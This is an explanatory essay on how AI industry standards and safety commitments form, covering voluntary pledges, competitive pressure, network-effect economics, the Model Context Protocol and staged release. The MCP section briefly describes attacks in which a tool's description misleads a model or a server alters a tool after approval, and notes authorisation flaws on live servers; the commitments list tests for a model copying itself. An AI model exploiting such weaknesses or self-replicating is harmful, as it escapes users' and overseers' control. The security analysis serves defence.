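# How AI industry standards emerge from commercial deployment, and whether companies keep to ethical norms

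## Standards, norms and voluntary commitments in the AI industry

Standards in the artificial intelligence (AI) industry are the shared rules by which companies build, connect, test and release AI systems. Official bodies wrote some of them, and legislatures wrote a few. Many others began as one company's product decision, which rivals copied and customers came to expect. In some cases lawmakers later put it into statute. The rules range from the format for sending text between programs to promises about what a company will do if its newest model could help someone build a biological weapon. Since about 2016, companies have published many promises about their own conduct, most of them not backed by law, while competing hard for users and money.

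### Kinds of standard

The World Trade Organization's definition of a "standard", reprinted in ANSI's *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), covers only documents that a recognised body has approved and that nobody is obliged to follow. A mandatory rule is called a "technical regulation". Recognised bodies whose members agree on standards include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the European bodies CEN and CENELEC, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). One such standard is ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. In the survey results in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 36% of organisations named it as an influence on their responsible-AI practices, compared with 60% for the European Union's data protection law.

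A de facto standard is a design or practice that becomes common because most firms adopt it, without an official body choosing it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, designed an interface called Chat Completions that let other companies' software send text to its models and get a reply. No committee voted on the design, but the software developer Simon Willison (2026) remarked in *Open Responses* that so many other products have cloned it that he had hoped for a common specification based on it.

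Law differs from both because a state can punish anyone who breaks it. California's Senate Bill 53, for instance, requires large AI developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it.

A rule can move between these categories. Electronic Design's *What's The Difference Between De Jure And De Facto Standards?* explains that a market-driven standard becomes a formal one if a standards organisation approves it. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes how a formal standard can then become binding if policymakers refer to it in regulation. The same paper describes standards bodies as industry-led and consensus-based, so companies have a large say even in formal standards.

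Technical standards govern how systems connect, while ethical standards govern what a company should do before and after it releases a product, such as paying outside experts to attack a new model to find dangerous behaviour before its release. The spread of a technical format is poor evidence that an ethical practice will spread the same way, because the incentives are quite different. If a company departs from a common format, its own customers must rewrite their code to use its product. Skipping a week of safety testing, however, lets the company finish a week sooner, and outsiders may never find out.

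An ethical norm is a shared expectation about how a company ought to behave, whether or not the law requires it. A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Self-regulation means that an industry writes and enforces its own rules.

### From principles to promises

Early AI ethics documents set out principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of AI ethics principles or guidelines from around the world, 88% of which were released after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18, and the list includes documents from Google, Microsoft, IBM and OpenAI. Transparency appeared in 73 of the 84 and justice and fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them.

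The documents agreed less than those counts suggest. Those that endorsed transparency differed over what a company should disclose, such as its source code, its use of data or the limits of its system, and over how to achieve transparency. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main proponents of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. It is hard to show that anyone has broken a principle this general, and Jobin and colleagues noted the suspicion that some companies used such documents to avoid regulation.

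On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot open to anyone. Google, which had invented the transformer architecture that ChatGPT uses, declared an internal "code red". On 6 February 2023 Google introduced a rival, Bard, one day before Microsoft had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT built in, according to Search Engine Land. Google opened Bard to the public in March.

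Governments now wanted something more specific than principles. On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments. The full text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to:

1. test new models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack a model to find its failures, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, to a model's ability to copy itself, and to bias;
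2. share information with governments and each other about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards;
3. protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders;
4. reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. develop ways to mark or trace AI-generated audio and visual content;
6. publish a report on each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests;
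7. prioritise research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are far easier for outsiders to check than others. They can see whether a company published a report with its new model. This is usually a system card, in which the developer describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards. A commitment to "prioritise" research is harder to check because nobody can say at what point a company has stopped doing so.

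Where the July commitments mention particular models, they apply only to those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. One of the seven companies could therefore release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to red-team it under the agreement. Eight more companies joined that September under a revised text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which instead covers models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Under the July scope, most of the newcomers would have promised rather little. Under both texts, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

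Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, pointed to a larger gap. The commitments did not specify how red-teaming results should affect the decision to release a model, or how a company should decide whether to make a model's weights public. A company could test a model, get an alarming result and release the model anyway without violating the literal terms of the commitments.

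The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, partly closed that gap. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the sixteen original signatories, which included most of the American developers, Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu.ai from China. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

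The signatories restated the substance of the eight White House commitments as current best practice. Their main new promise was that each would publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models (those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time). They were to do so before the next summit, in France in February 2025. Each company undertook to:

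- assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release and, where appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company had adequately reduced it, and check how close its models are to them;
- explain which safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
- set out what it will do if a model reaches one, and in the extreme case not develop or deploy the model at all.

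Companies usually express such a line as a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. The final item is a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not in place. The signatories also promised to assign staff and resources to the work, to publish how they were carrying it out, and to explain what part, if any, outsiders play in checking them. They could withhold details that would increase risk if published, or that would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society.

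This text is much firmer than the 2023 one, but it has two weaknesses. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate", so two signatories can keep the same promise with very different levels of caution. The text also allows a company's approach to "evolve", as long as the company publishes the change and its reasons.

Chinese companies separately made similar promises. In December 2024, seventeen of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). They pledged to assess the safety of models before making them public and to keep testing them afterwards.

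### The first laws, and another voluntary accord

Laws aimed at severe risks from frontier models arrived in 2025. In the European Union, the AI Act puts binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", and a code of practice from July 2025 gives those companies one way to show that they comply. California enacted Senate Bill 53 in September 2025, effective 1 January 2026, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Both state laws require large developers to publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories had voluntarily promised to do, and add deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the state.

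China had binding rules on generative AI before any of these. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing services that could sway public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues judge that China's rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophe, so they recommend that Chinese regulators also require safety frameworks.

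The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed another voluntary agreement. The companies that signed this "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The agreement relies on internal controls and outside audits, and Trump called it "morally binding". The companies had already taken or promised some of its steps (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Three years after the first White House commitments, which were meant as a bridge to regulation, federal policy for frontier developers still rested largely on promises.

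### What commercial pressure consists of

The pressure on these promises often comes from launch deadlines. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged that without ChatGPT the company would probably have launched its own chatbot some months later, because the product "still had a lot of issues". *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former employees, reports that Google scored products for readiness in several categories before launch. In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, told the responsible innovation group that fairness might not need to reach 99% and that "80, 85 percent, or something" could be enough, although child safety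 still had to reach 100%.

The following March, according to people familiar with the matter, Gennai overruled a risk evaluation in which members of the team had concluded that Bard was not ready. Gennai says she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra safeguards and disclaimers. Some employees thought that Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots. Pichai's remark supports the conclusion that Google launched earlier than it otherwise would have, and both accounts of Gennai's role are compatible with it.

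Market share is the reason that dates matter so much. By late 2025 the positions had reversed. Google reported 650 million monthly users for its Gemini chatbot, OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a code red of his own. He moved resources into improving ChatGPT and postponed other projects, including advertising. (That memo is evidence of competitive alarm. Nothing in Goldman's account of it indicates that OpenAI cut safety work.)

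Investors and computing costs make the race harder to leave. Goldman reported that OpenAI at the time expected almost $10 billion in revenue from ChatGPT for the year and was counting on raising another $100 billion while it burned through cash. A company in that position has to show growth to the investors it will soon ask for money. Much of the money goes on data centres and their chips. Rugaber and colleagues put infrastructure spending by the firms that attended the September 2026 meeting in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Owning a data centre costs roughly the same whether a finished model is waiting for another round of tests or customers are paying to use it.

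Competition could cause a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safeguards because its rivals might, or a race to the top, in which one firm's stronger practice leads the others to match it. Some companies have provided for a race to the bottom in their policies with a competitor-contingent clause, which makes a company's safeguards depend on what its rivals do. But competitive pressure does not determine every decision. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on 28 September 2026, the day before the White House meeting.

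### Three ways of falling short

A company that departs from ethical norms may break a promise, weaken the promise before it takes effect, or never adopt a norm that others accept. People tend to confuse these, but counting only broken promises would favour whichever company promised least.

A company breaks a promise when the promise is in force and the company does not do what it promised. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* describes a possible case from April 2024, when Politico found that three of four developers had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute access to test their systems before release. The four had agreed to open their systems to such testing at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain the previous November. The case is not clear-cut, since "yet to" could mean that the companies were refusing or merely late.

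A company can avoid breaking a safety commitment by weakening it first. For example, a developer that expects its next model to cross a threshold in its safety framework could raise the threshold a month beforehand. If it publishes the change with its reasons, it has complied with the Seoul text, and an auditor who compares its conduct with the current version of the framework will find nothing wrong. Google's fairness score is a smaller example, although that standard was internal and not a public promise. Some revisions are justified, because the science of testing models is young and a company may have set its first threshold in the wrong place. Judging a revision requires looking at what changed, when it changed, and what the company was about to release.

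Never adopting a norm is the hardest of the three to establish, because the norm has to exist first. In 2023 Meta let the public download some of its most advanced models, while most of the other White House signatories did not. Ee and O'Brien treat this as an open disagreement among the seven signatories, with serious arguments on each side, so Meta was not violating a shared expectation. A missing signature can also be misleading. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul, but seven months later both signed the Chinese commitments, which include a pledge to assess models before release.

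## How one company's technical design becomes the common standard

Companies copy a rival's technical design mainly because their customers, and the developers who write software for those customers, benefit when everyone uses the same one. Economists worked out much of the theory in the 1980s, with telephones, keyboards and computers in mind, and it fits AI interfaces fairly well. It also helps explain how a design can dominate the market before anyone has settled its security rules.

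### Network effects

A product has a network effect if each user gains more from it as other people adopt it. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, distinguished direct effects from indirect ones. The telephone has a direct effect because every new subscriber is another person to call. Indirect effects work through a second product, such as software. Someone choosing a personal computer in 1985 wanted to know how many other people owned that type because a popular machine would have more software.

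In Katz and Shapiro's model, a buyer is willing to pay r + v(y). Here r is what the product would be worth to that buyer if nobody else used it, and v(y) is the extra value of belonging to a network of y users. The extra value grows with the network, though each new user adds a little less than the one before. Buyers have to choose before they know how big any network will become, so y is a forecast. If A is the highest stand-alone value that any buyer puts on the product, and z is the number of units that all firms sell between them, a firm can charge:

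p = A + v(y) − z

For any given level of total sales, a firm can charge more once buyers expect its network to grow, even if its product has not changed.

Buyers can make a firm dominant by expecting it to dominate, because they will then pay more for its product and it will sell more. With the same costs and buyers, the model can end with one firm or several, depending only on what people expected at the start. If all the products work together, they form a single network, and the model has only one outcome, in which the firms share the market equally.

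Firms can usually decide whether to make their products compatible, and they don't all want to. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society overall, while firms with small networks tend to favour it, sometimes even when it would leave society worse off.

### Lock-in

Early choices can matter long after the reasons for them have gone, and the best-known example is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of an early machine so that its typebars would jam less often. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival makers soon had mechanisms that avoided jamming altogether. The home row of one rival layout, the "Ideal", held ten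 letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these rival machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David's explanation has three parts. First, a keyboard was only useful to a typist who knew its layout. Second, as more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which gave new typists more reason to learn it. Third, retraining typists was expensive, while changing the keys on a machine was getting cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. Touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, and its pioneers developed it on Remington's QWERTY machine. David thinks this was enough to make QWERTY's very slender lead permanent.

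Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, built a general model in which each technology improves as more people adopt it. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, give a simple example. Most people prefer technology B, but the first person to choose happens to prefer A. The second person prefers B but would be its only user, and so may settle for A. If so, A has even more users by the time the third person chooses, and everyone from then on picks A too. Arthur concluded that chance events can lock an economy into a technology that is not necessarily efficient, that nobody could have predicted from supply and demand, and that ordinary taxes and subsidies will not easily displace.

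Researchers still dispute how often this happens. David relied partly on US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which typists who switched to a rival layout soon repaid the cost of retraining. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the evidence against QWERTY and argued that markets will typically move to the best available technology if the gains exceed the cost of switching. In *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient solutions to the technical problems of their time. Farrell and Klemperer point out that Arthur's model exaggerates the difficulty of starting a new network because its adopters consider only how many users a technology already has and ignore those who might join later.

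The dispute is hard to settle. Farrell and Simcoe (2011) note in *Four Paths to Compatibility* that a proper test would need something like a random early lead for one of two technologies that clearly differ in quality, and such cases are difficult to find. Wide adoption of an AI interface is therefore weak evidence of its quality, since developers have good reason to adopt a mediocre design that everyone else already uses.

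### Committees and markets

Firms can meet in a committee and agree on a design before anyone commits to one, instead of leaving the choice to the market. *Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares the two methods.

Suppose two firms each have a design. A firm gains 3 if both end up using its own design and 2 if both use the rival's. In the market, each must decide whether to commit irrevocably to its own design without knowing what the other will do. If exactly one commits, the other adopts that firm's design. Both get 0 if both commit, because the market splits, or if neither commits, because there is no standard.

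The firms are in equilibrium when each commits with probability 0.6. Committing then yields 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 on average and holding back yields 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so neither firm can do better by changing its behaviour. The chance that exactly one commits is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%. There is a 36% chance that both commit and a 16% chance that neither does. Each firm gains 1.2 on average, well below the 2 it would have had by accepting its rival's design.

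If two firms in a committee both insist on their own designs, they can meet again, because neither has shipped anything yet. If each insisted with the same probability of 0.6 at every meeting, they would have a 48% chance of agreeing at the first meeting, 73% by the second and 86% by the third, and they would nearly always agree eventually. Real firms would probably take longer, because insisting is less risky in a committee than in the market, so they would insist more often.

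Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any eventual agreement by a tenth, and firms that have not yet committed or agreed can try again. In equilibrium, each firm commits with probability of about 0.42 per round in the market, but insists with probability of about 0.84 per round in the committee.

| Method | Chance of a common design | Average number of rounds | Average gain per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
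| Market | 74% | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| Committee | 100% | 3.7 | 1.96 |
| Coin toss at the start | 100% | 1 | 2.50 |

The payoffs here are invented, but the pattern is the one Farrell and Saloner derived in 1988. Their committee is slower than their market but coordinates more often, and it does better even after allowing for the value of speed. The committee is still wasteful, since Farrell and Simcoe (2009), in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*, observe that in the 1988 analysis an immediate random choice, such as a coin toss, beats it when the two firms are in the same position.

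A coin toss is only this attractive if the designs are equally good. Farrell and Simcoe therefore modeled the case where each firm privately knows the quality of its own proposal. Firms with better proposals hold out longer, so the committee tends to pick the better one. The drawback is delay, which grows with vested interest, their term for how much more a firm gains from winning than from losing. They found that a neutral participant with the power to break a deadlock could improve on both the committee and the coin toss.

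Farrell and Saloner also looked at a mixture, in which firms negotiate but either may commit without waiting for agreement. In their model, this does better than the committee alone, though both firms may still commit at once and split the market.

### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a set of rules for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. A language model only produces text, so other software has to carry its requests to tools, such as a calendar or a company's database, and bring back the answers. Before there was a common protocol, developers had to write a separate connector for each combination of AI application and tool.

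If every application needs a separate connector for every tool, n applications and m tools require n × m connectors. Under MCP, the maker of each application writes one "client" and the owner of each tool writes one "server". Any client can connect to any server, so the total is n + m. For 10 applications and 50 tools, that is 60 pieces of software instead of 500. Adding an eleventh application would take one new client instead of another 50 connectors.

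MCP has an indirect network effect of the kind Katz and Shapiro described. Each new server makes it more worthwhile to add MCP to an application, and each new application that supports MCP makes it more worthwhile to write a server.

Anthropic released MCP in November 2024 as an open standard that anyone could use. Microsoft and OpenAI announced support in March 2025, and Google did so in April. By December, the Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) could list ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products with MCP clients, along with 10,000 active servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building them. (The download figure is a poor guide to the number of developers, since automated systems often download the same kit again and again.)

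Anthropic's choice fits Katz and Shapiro's theory that firms with small networks tend to favour compatibility, since it had far fewer consumer users than OpenAI. OpenAI's choice is harder to explain, because the theory predicts that the firm with the largest network will resist compatibility. I think the best explanation is that MCP did not threaten the network OpenAI cared about.

OpenAI kept ChatGPT's users and gained access to thousands of tools that others had built. It also had little to protect, because it had closed its earlier ChatGPT plugin system in 2024. Farrell and Simcoe noted in a 2011 survey that firms prefer to standardise the parts that complement their own technology, and to stay distinct from rivals where they have a technical advantage. AI developers compete mostly on their models, and a common connector makes every model more useful.

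On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block co-founded the new foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Cloudflare and Bloomberg. Willison's *Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) put the price of founding platinum membership at $350,000.

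A company can have a commercial reason to give away a successful design. Rivals that build on its platform have to worry that it will change the terms once leaving has become expensive. Farrell and Simcoe describe how the owner can ease this worry by handing the design to a standards organisation, as Xerox did with Ethernet, the technology for wired computer networks. The worry can't have been overwhelming in MCP's case, since OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had all adopted the protocol months before Anthropic gave it up. The transfer probably did less to attract those three than to keep them and reassure smaller companies.

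MCP grew quickly under its new owner. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported 305 member organisations on 22 October, including Ant Group and the Royal Bank of Canada. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January. The foundation has an interest in impressive figures, and the multiple means little without the January number, but calls more than doubled in August alone.

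The protocol also changed substantially. Jaiswal (2026), in *MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that the protocol's designers originally had in mind one application communicating with a server on the same computer. The two kept a connection open, and the server stored information from earlier requests. This design is awkward for a busy online service, which needs to spread requests over many machines. In the version of 28 July 2026, each request therefore carries everything needed to process it, so any available machine can handle it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes this version as a break with the earlier standard.

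So lock-in had not frozen MCP's design after twenty months. It helped that MCP had maintainers who could publish a new version, whereas nobody was in charge of QWERTY. Switching to another protocol is still getting harder. In September 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) launched the first official certification for MCP skills, and people trained in one protocol, a little like David's typists, have a reason to stay with what they learned.

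### What the first version left out

The first version of MCP had no rules for authorisation, the process by which a server checks who is making a request and what they are allowed to do. Anthropic left this to whoever implemented the protocol. That was fairly reasonable for a server on the user's own computer, because the server already runs with the user's permissions, but much less so for a server on the open internet that can read a company's files.

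MCP's maintainers added an optional authorisation scheme in March 2025, four months after the protocol's release. It uses OAuth, an IETF standard that lets people give an application limited access to an account without sharing their password. Later versions revised the scheme, and Jaiswal lists further security improvements to it among the changes for July 2026.

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (May 2026) found that 40.55% of 7,973 live remote servers, or roughly 3,200, exposed their tools without any authentication, more than a year after the authorisation scheme appeared. Some of these servers may not have needed authentication, such as those that only look up the weather. The percentage is therefore an upper limit on the share that were wrongly open.

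The researchers then tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The most common kind, affecting 96.6% of the servers, involved dynamic client registration, which lets a new application register with a server automatically. The sample included only servers the researchers were able to test, so it may not be typical, but that would not easily explain why every server had a flaw.

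Registration was the weak point probably because MCP is so open. With traditional OAuth, a service's operators often know in advance which applications will connect to it. MCP's appeal is that any client can work with any server, even if their developers have never heard of each other. This reduces the number of connectors needed from n × m to n + m, but it also makes it harder for a server to identify the clients that connect to it.

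Authorisation varies, and so does the way applications ask a person to approve an action before a tool runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) found that developers use a range of mechanisms for this. Researchers have also described attacks in which a tool's description misleads the model, or in which a server changes what a tool does after the user has agreed to it. Few studies have measured how common such problems are on live servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026), which set out to test live servers for ten categories of weakness, identified the scan of 7,973 servers as the only earlier large-scale study of live systems.

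None of this proves that a committee would have produced safer servers. OAuth came from a formal standards body, and all 119 servers that used it still had flaws. The case illustrates that some mistakes come to light faster than others. If a developer gets MCP's message format wrong, the connection fails at once and the developer fixes it, but a server without authorisation works normally until somebody abuses it. Network effects push developers to get the format right but do very little for security.

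### Why formal bodies finish later

Most formal standards bodies work by consensus, which ISO defines as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Any important participant can therefore delay a standard. In other kinds of negotiation, the winner could pay the loser to give way, but standards bodies discourage such payments, partly because competing firms that pay each other to agree may break antitrust law. The process often becomes a contest over who will give up first. According to the 1991 annual report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which Farrell and Simcoe cite, developing a standard took an average of 87 months.

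In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2010) tried to measure how much of the delay in setting standards comes from commercial conflict. The data cover proposals to the IETF between 1993 and 2003, when the internet was turning from an academic network into a business. The private sector's share of IETF participants rose from about 50% in 1993 to over 80% by 2001. Proposals that became standards took an average of 774 days from first submission to final revision.

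Those two facts alone don't show that companies caused the delay, since the technology may also have become more complicated. Simcoe therefore compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental papers, which go through the same process but do not receive its endorsement, so companies have little reason to fight over them. These papers took 595 days on average. By comparing how the delays for each type varied with private-sector participation, Simcoe estimated that every extra percentage point of participation added 7.8 days to the time for a standard. The 30-point increase during the 1990s would then account for about eight months.

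The estimate depends on both types of document facing the same ordinary delays. It could also be wrong if authors moved their most controversial proposals out of the standards track, a possibility Simcoe used several statistical methods to address. Some of the delay may have been worthwhile, because proposals can improve while a committee argues about them.

The European Union's AI Act depends on a process like this. It sets out in general terms the duties of companies with "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. European standards are supposed to supply the detail, and a company that follows an officially recognised standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties it covers. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write these standards by the end of April 2025. They missed the deadline, which left less time before most of the high-risk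 duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to change the dates. Under its proposal, the duties would start to apply only after the Commission had confirmed that standards or other support were available, and at the latest in December 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2028 for those that form part of products such as machinery. (Providers of general-purpose models had a separate code of practice and did not need to wait for these standards.)

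Simcoe's results apply only partly to the European standards. Companies at the IETF were often competing to have their own technology chosen, but the European standards cover matters such as risk management and data quality, where there may be no single design to compete over. Companies still have reasons to disagree, because a strict requirement costs some of them more than others. They are also under no pressure from network effects to move quickly, so they can wait for the official text.

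### The case for letting the market go first

Speed is the most obvious advantage of the market route. Three of Anthropic's largest competitors supported MCP within five months, and it had about 10,000 servers within thirteen. The average standard in Simcoe's data was still a draft at that point. The comparison somewhat overstates MCP's speed advantage, because Anthropic released the protocol without the authorisation rules that a committee might have spent months arguing over. But developers had a working protocol in the meantime, and for low-risk uses they lost little by starting early.

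A second advantage is that people learn what a design needs by using it. In 2024 a committee would have had to guess whether MCP would mostly connect programs on one computer or serve millions of requests over the internet. By 2026 the maintainers knew, and could redesign the protocol accordingly. Farrell and Simcoe also point out that companies have little incentive to contribute technology to a committee before they can see a commercial use for it. Competition can even show that no single standard is necessary. Engineers conceived Bluetooth as a standard for home networks, but Wi-Fi took that market and Bluetooth came to be used in headsets and keyboards.

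A design that starts in the market can move to open governance later. MCP did so after a year. Robots.txt, the file in which a website lists the pages that automated crawlers should avoid, dates from 1994 but became a formal IETF specification only in 2022.

MCP is a favourable example, though, because no large rival committed to a competing protocol at the same time. In the two-firm case, it corresponds to the 48% of outcomes in which one firm moves and the other follows. People who judge the market route by its famous standards tend to overlook the 36% in which both firms commit and the market splits. Farrell and Simcoe cite research on two such contests, over video discs and 56K modems, in which customers put off buying anything because they were unsure which side would win.

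Open governance also has limits, because the standards remain voluntary. The Agentic AI Foundation can improve MCP's authorisation rules, but the operators of several thousand open servers still have to decide to use them.

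## How release practices became safety standards

Safety practices gain little from the network effects that spread MCP, but some have spread anyway. Less than seven years after one company made an improvised decision about a single model, laws in Europe, California and New York called for written safety policies.

### Staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but declined to release the full version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use it to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It released a smaller model with 117 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 1.5 billion in the full version. OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

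OpenAI knew that other researchers could build something similar, but it hoped the delay would at first limit how many did and give the field time to discuss the consequences. In May it turned the decision into a method called staged release, in which a developer publishes a family of models gradually so that people can study the effects of each before the next. It published a version with 345 million parameters, partly because many others could already train an equally capable model, and shared the two larger versions only with partners in AI and security.

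OpenAI released all four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Some people doubted that it should have held anything back. The fast.ai post *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing the full model because it found that this side of the debate had received little thoughtful attention, but it did not claim to know the right answer.

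Staged release works only if the developer controls when each stage begins. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights, and somebody leaked them 12 days later. That left far too little time for serious research on the model's social effects, which takes several weeks, months or sometimes years, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

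Of the practices OpenAI tried with GPT-2, early access for selected outsiders lasted better than releasing successively larger versions of the model. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and was still testing it in March 2023, with help from more than 50 outside experts. This practice also had a precedent in computer security, where teams had long brought in outsiders to attack their systems. In July 2023, seven companies included outside testing among the promises they made at the White House.

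### Learning from use

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering its models through an interface that let customers send them text without receiving the weights. The company could watch how people used a model, block those who abused it, and change the model. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment, in which it releases a model early, learns from how people use it, adjusts it, and releases it again.

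OpenAI defended iterative deployment in *Language model safety and misuse*, arguing that deployment had taught it far more about safety than research alone could have. Misuse often took different forms from those the company had feared most, and real use exposed weaknesses in its tests. In a 2023 statement to a US Senate forum, Aleksander Mądry, then OpenAI's head of preparedness, also credited iterative deployment with much of the company's understanding. For example, OpenAI used data from earlier models to make GPT-4 harder to "jailbreak", or trick into ignoring its rules.

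In June 2022 OpenAI and two smaller developers, Cohere and AI21 Labs, turned their experience into advice for the whole industry, in *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022). They recommended that developers:

- publish rules against harmful uses and enforce them with monitoring, content filters and limits on use;
- evaluate models properly, reduce harmful behaviour and document known weaknesses;
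- consult people from varied backgrounds, publish what they learn about misuse, and treat everyone in the supply chain with respect, including the workers who label data and review outputs.

Anthropic, Google and Microsoft supplied statements of support, but none included a promise to follow the practices. The advice also had no test that a model must pass before release. Parts of it, such as reporting a model's limits, returned in the White House commitments a year later, but the recommendation about workers did not.

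The main objection to iterative deployment is that the public is harmed while the company learns. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, observed that systematic errors in commercial AI systems had come to light only after the systems were in use and affected people complained. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers then showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. The companies could have found these errors before launch, instead of through public use, by testing on a more varied set of faces.

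OpenAI's argument is much stronger for misuse that nobody predicted, because testers cannot look for what they have not thought of. It is weakest for harms that cannot be undone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that traditional high-risk industries improved gradually by learning from accidents, and that an AI-enabled biological weapon might leave little opportunity to learn. People who suffer smaller harms did not agree to take part either, and improving the next version does not compensate them.

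### From model card to system card

Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, wanted developers to document such errors in advance. They proposed that every released model come with a "model card" of one or two pages, describing what the model was for, what it was unsuitable for, and how well it performed for different groups of people and combinations of groups.

The combinations matter because a low overall error rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose a developer tests a face detector on 1,000 people, 100 of whom are darker-skinned women. If it misses 20 of those women and 9 of everyone else, its overall error rate is only 2.9%, but its error rate for darker-skinned women is 20%. Mitchell and colleagues hoped that if model cards became standard, buyers could compare models on such figures before choosing one.

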